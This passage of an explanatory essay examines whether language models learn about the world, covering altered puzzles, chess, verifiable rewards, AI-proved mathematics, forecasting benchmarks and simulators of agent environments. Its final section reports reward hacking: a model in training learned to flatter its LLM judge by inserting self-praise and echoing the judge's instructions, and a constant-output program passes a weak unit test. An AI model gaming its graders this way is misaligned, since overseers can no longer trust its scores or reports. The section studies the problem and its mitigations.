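A model that fails an altered puzzle may be unable to solve it, or it may be able to but respond to the familiar wording instead. Malek and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using pairs of puzzles with the same logic.

One of their originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two colours must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference started as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

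The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The original method, which checks whether the difference between the purple and yellow counts is a multiple of three, still works and now gives "yes" because the difference is zero. A model that answers "no" has therefore kept the old conclusion without redoing the check.

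Malek and colleagues then wrote a version with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, in which any two fans of different teams who meet both switch to the third team. They reworded 64 altered puzzles in this way, and every model did better on the reworded puzzles than on those that kept the famous wording. The models could therefore solve some of these problems when the wording did not resemble a famous puzzle, though habit may not have caused every error.

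To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is further evidence of habit, because a general weakness at reasoning would not explain both results.

The base 9 results are harder to classify. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing its parameters. The examples may have led GPT-4 to use a method it already had, but they also showed the method, so GPT-4 may have learned part of the method from the prompt.

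Some failures on easy problems are unrelated to familiar wording. Malek and colleagues found that o1 counted several words at once almost perfectly in a short paragraph, but its accuracy fell below 40% in very long ones. They attribute failures like this to small errors that accumulate over many steps and to difficulty finding the relevant parts of a long text.

### Whether people do the same

People also let familiar patterns override what they read. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. This resembles decoding "owl" as "own". They also cite evidence that bilingual people solve maths problems better in the language they practised them in. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers likewise depended on how the numbers were written. It was 46% for digits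 and 17% for words in alternating capitals.

The researchers expect such effects to be weaker in people, especially on tasks with a fixed rule, but they didn't test people. Wu and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that people can adapt to unfamiliar rules given enough time.

Fascendini and colleagues did test 100 people, who solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, the reverse of the models' pattern. They looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles. But the comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers excluded responses from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorised many of them. Participants also had unlimited time, whereas the models answered without extended reasoning. A fairer test would give the altered riddles to people who have memorised the originals.

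If such people made the same mistakes, a language model's mistakes would not show that it lacks a model of the world, since people have one and still misread sentences. But the language model's answers would be no more reliable. People may be better at noticing that a problem is difficult. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 15 problems it had just got wrong, on a scale from 1 for easy to 10 for hard, it gave all of them a 1.

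### Weak moves at chess

The blog post *LLMs aren’t world models* (2025) uses chess to argue for the content claim. Its author deliberately played weak moves, which a model would rarely have seen in training. The model replied sensibly until about move 10, then tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a second attempt in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. The author concludes that models have read a huge number of chess games without learning that a legal move depends on where the pieces are, because knowing this would hardly help them predict the next move.

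A language model that plays chess badly after weak moves may still represent the board. Memorised sequences may be enough to predict a popular opening, but most positions later in a game are new, and a predictor that doesn't track the pieces will do badly there. Othello-GPT learned to represent the Othello board from moves alone, though the version trained on championship games did poorly on random moves. A chess model trained mostly on sensible play could have the same problem with weak moves, in which case its representation of the board would be unreliable in unfamiliar positions.

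Two games against unnamed models are also weak evidence about how models play at the end of 2026. A better test would have a program play random legal moves against a named model, without showing the model the board, and count how often the model replied with an illegal move. Running the test with and without extended reasoning would show whether reasoning lets the model reconstruct the position.

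The post also predicts that language models will never manage large codebases on their own, since they can't even keep track of chess pieces. This prediction looks poor now that models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent can reopen a file to check what is there, whereas the model in the chess game had to work out the position from the list of moves.

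## Systems that also learn from outcomes, tools and measurements

An agent that reopens a file to check its contents doesn't have to guess them from similar files in its training text. Most current systems can get information this way. Their developers also train them on whether an answer passes a check, and this training can reward a correct answer that few people would write.

### One training step with a verifiable reward

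A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a proof checker, a program test or a comparison with a known answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training on verifiable rewards works much like training on human preferences, but it does not need a second model to score responses.

Take the sum 35 + 26 in base 9, where the answer is 62, and suppose a model gets it right in one attempt out of four. A common method works like this:

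1. The model writes four attempts, each with some reasoning and an answer. Three end in 61 and one ends in 62.
2. A program compares each answer with 62. It gives the matching attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. An algorithm shifts the parameters so that the tokens in the right attempt become more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

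Pretraining mostly pushes a model toward answering 61 to "35 + 26 =", because that is what usually follows in text. A model that predicts text about the museum scores best by matching how often writers give each answer, whereas a model that gets 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one scores best by always giving the true answer, even if most writers are wrong. But someone has to supply the true answer for this scoring, perhaps by trying the museum door.

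The method also needs the model to succeed sometimes. If all four attempts ended in 61, step 3 would give four zeros and the parameters would not change. When Patel interviewed Sutton, he argued that pretraining helps here because imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and can learn from those. Sutton disagreed, saying that prior knowledge has to be about some truth and that predicting text does not define one. That may be so, but the training step needs pretraining only to produce a model that tries methods that sometimes work, and people have written down many such methods.

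### What tools and images add

A language model that runs code still reads the output as text, but a program generates that text instead of a person. A command that lists the files in a folder includes the ones a person might find too boring to mention, and popular misconceptions don't affect the list. Web search is different because it mostly retrieves more text written by people.

Photographs also record much that writers leave out. For example, a photograph may show 37 people at a stadium, but nobody puts that number in the caption. People still choose what to photograph, so images have their own reporting bias.

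A model can read a measurement without learning from it. For example, unless the information in a file listing is stored somewhere, the model won't have it in the next conversation. Training with rewards changes the model's parameters, so it comes closer to the learning from surprise that Sutton asks for.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

Mathematics has the best checks. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a text that only resembles a proof will almost certainly fail.

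In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than in the worst case. The proof works in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had previously proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya in three. The model produced the proof on 18 October, a version in Lean followed the next day, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October.

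No model could have copied this proof, because nobody had written it before. The same announcement included a result that is even harder to explain as imitation. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Most experts believed it and hundreds of papers relied on it, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have supported it. OpenAI's system proved it false, and Lean verified the proof.

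OpenAI had published a much larger set of results on 6 October, alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. The release lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results are general arguments, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many cases.

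The ability claim is therefore false for mathematics, because these systems can prove things that people had not written and in some cases did not expect. The results are weaker evidence about pretraining alone. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, and we can't tell from a finished proof how much of the skill behind it came from text and how much from rewards.

### Whether events are different

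These successes fit Sutton's view, because he already makes an exception for mathematics, which he compares to planning. But he told Patel that "the empirical world has to be learned". In his account, knowledge consists of predictions about a stream of actions, sensations and rewards. A system can test this knowledge by comparing each prediction with what happens next.

The axioms and definitions determine whether a proof is valid, so a computer can check it without observing anything else, but it can't find out by calculation alone whether a museum changed its Monday hours last week. A system trained mainly on text may still be able to predict events, and forecasting competitions test whether it can.

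The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which combine many people's bets or estimates into a probability.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google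 DeepMind.

A noisy comparison can produce a high p-value even when there is a real gap. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable with time.

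Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them, so its forecasts also depend on much more than a language model's memory.

### The objections to parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human figures come from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The company also thinks many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are too easy to answer from data.

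Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

Its most important objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A market price summarises what traders believe, so a system that copies it is predicting what people would say about the future, which Sutton agrees language models can do.

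In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much the price matters. Higher scores on the benchmark are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
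| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price, and worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were clearly worse than the price they were shown. After correcting for running 527 tests, Dominus found no entry clearly better than the price, even among the superforecasters, who also saw it.

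Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had named both in advance. That reason holds for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already ahead on many of the same questions.

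A test with a fresh human baseline avoids the problem of comparing new systems with forecasts from 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus has a team of its best human forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems, or bots, in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the humans, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team against human team |
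|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is well within chance (p = 0.935). The humans were a team, which answers another of Good Judgment's complaints, although four of the ten individual humans still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he says they are now close.

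These systems can now predict public events about as well as very good human forecasters. But they do so with recent news, and sometimes with other people's forecasts, on questions that people find interesting enough to ask. Predicting public events is also a different skill from predicting the consequences of one's own actions.

### Training on what happened

Most leading systems in forecasting competitions have used general models without extra training in forecasting. Developers can also train a model directly on how events turned out. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) built a training set from about 10,000 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones.

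Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, gave a model news articles published up to a certain date and a yes-or-no question about what would happen next. The model wrote four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability p. Once the outcome was known, the reward for each forecast was

$$R = y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were as follows:

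| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.88 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.04 |
| 60% | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.62 |

Training then makes the reasoning behind the 90% forecast more likely and the reasoning behind the 20% forecast less likely, as with the sum in base 9.

For a single event, this can reward overconfidence, because the true chance may have been only 20%. Over many events with that chance, however, a model earns the highest average reward by answering 20%. It then averages −0.50, while a model that always answers 90% averages −1.86.

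Apart from the base of the logarithm, this reward is the negative of the surprise used in pretraining, but it is based on surprise at what happened rather than at the word somebody wrote. So the model can no longer improve its score by matching a common mistake.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. The table gives results for 293 questions from Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

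| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, untrained for this task | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Before it was trained on outcomes, the smaller model did hardly better than answering 50% every time, despite everything it had learned from text. About 5,000 yes-or-no outcomes cannot have taught it much about politics or business. More likely, it learned to use the information it already had and to give less confident answers.

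*Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from Thinking Machines, fits this reading. It rewards each forecast with 1 minus its squared error. On later events, training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average reward from 0.800 to 0.829, while the share of its forecasts on the right side of 50% rose only from 72.9% to 75.3%. A larger model, GLM-5.3, gained more on both measures.

The forecasting company Mantic trained a small model, gpt-oss-120b, to forecast about as well as much stronger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The model gained 7 points when it received background research and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them.

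That result is less certain because the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran until December 2025. Background material for an autumn question could have revealed what happened in the spring. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims that AI has matched superforecasters when they are based only on tests on past events, because later information often leaks into such tests. Turtel and colleagues and the training recipe avoid this particular overlap by testing only on events later than those used in training.

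In these projects, researchers prepared the background material in advance. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses a live stream of questions and lets the model run its own searches during training.

All these forecasters learn from ground truth in Sutton's sense, since they make a prediction and then find out what happened. But they only observe events, so they never learn what their own actions would do. An election forecast at this scale, for example, doesn't change the election.

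### Predicting how an environment responds

Another group of models does learn to predict the results of actions. Each model takes the current state of a website, a computer or a text game, along with an action an agent might take there, and predicts the response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these text world models in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. The next tokens here are the world's response to an action, so Sutton's objection that the next token is the model's own action does not apply.

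In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on records of GPT-4o working in several text environments, with 40,000 to 70,000 records for each environment discussed below. To test the models over long sequences, they had seven AI agents attempt tasks in environments the models simulated. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environments and divided the success rate of those replays by the agents' success rate when working there directly. A ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal.

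| Environment | Next response exactly right | Ratio over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

These figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three worked examples in its prompt and no special training, predicted 77% of the ALFWorld responses and 57% of the WebShop ones. It had learned a fair amount from text about how such environments work, though less than the much smaller model learned from direct experience.

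The two columns measure different things. TextWorld's first score is too low because correct responses that are worded differently count as wrong. In WebShop, if every inexact response ruined the task, only about 9% of ten-step tasks would survive (0.79 to the tenth power), so many errors are evidently harmless.

WebShop is hard to simulate mainly because of its search results. A household simulator can infer that an apple is in the fridge because the agent put it there, but no rule determines which shoes a shop has in stock. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, most of the drift disappeared and the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

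The simulations were also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's records had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of records from four different agents raised that ratio to 0.81 but lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75. The Othello and taxi networks had a similar weakness when they learned only from expert games or shortest paths. Using data from real environments doesn't remove this weakness, because someone still chooses which actions to record.

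*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects, phones and web search, using more than 10 million records of interactions. Its first training stage uses ordinary next-token prediction, but much of the text consists of what computers returned after an agent acted, so the model learns about the consequences of actions by predicting it.

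To test it, the researchers had another language model score each prediction against the real response, from 0 to 100. The largest version averaged 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software projects but only 37.8 on web search, and no model scored higher on search. A program's output largely follows from the code and the files, whereas search results depend on arbitrary facts that keep changing. In these environments, the results roughly match Sutton's distinction between what a system can compute and what it has to find out.

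Several general models did better than the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model on phones, websites and desktop computers, although the test described every screen in text. The researchers credit the general models' training on images. This explanation is plausible because screen layouts are visual, but the researchers did not test it separately.

### When a system learns the grader

A check can differ from what it is supposed to measure, just as text can differ from the world. In the earlier unit-test example, a function should double its input, and the test checks that f(3) is 6. A program that returns 6 for every input passes. If this is the only test, training rewards that program as much as the correct one.

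A weakness in the check that scores a model's attempts is more dangerous than a mistake in pretraining text. A false sentence on a web page stays the same however the model responds. During training with rewards, the model produces new attempts and the algorithm reinforces those that score well, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness that an attempt happens to hit.

In the last stage of training, the Qwen team used a language model as a judge to rate each predicted response for qualities such as accuracy and realism. The model being trained learned to insert praise for its own work into the predictions. For example, a simulated computer would report "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The model also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised the score without making the simulation more faithful.

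*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that three changes helped. The researchers took a tenth of the reward from fixed rules that praise could not influence. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable, such as the contents of a file. They also showed the judge the predicted response without the reasoning that led to it. These changes reduce the problem, but nine-tenths of the reward still depends on a judge that learned from text.

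Forecasting is better protected, though its outcomes are often determined from text too. Turtel and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from later news whether each event had happened. Gemini is not shown the forecasts, so their confident wording can't affect its judgment. But if newspapers report an event wrongly, the reward is wrong as well. The researchers also discarded questions that Gemini could not resolve with confidence. This removes many bad labels, but it also skews training towards events that journalists cover clearly, which reintroduces a form of reporting bias.

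Lean leaves the least room for such errors, because persuasive writing has no effect on whether a proof step is valid. But Lean verifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. As Leech and colleagues point out, that statement may not mean the same as the original problem, and someone who understands the problem has to compare the two.
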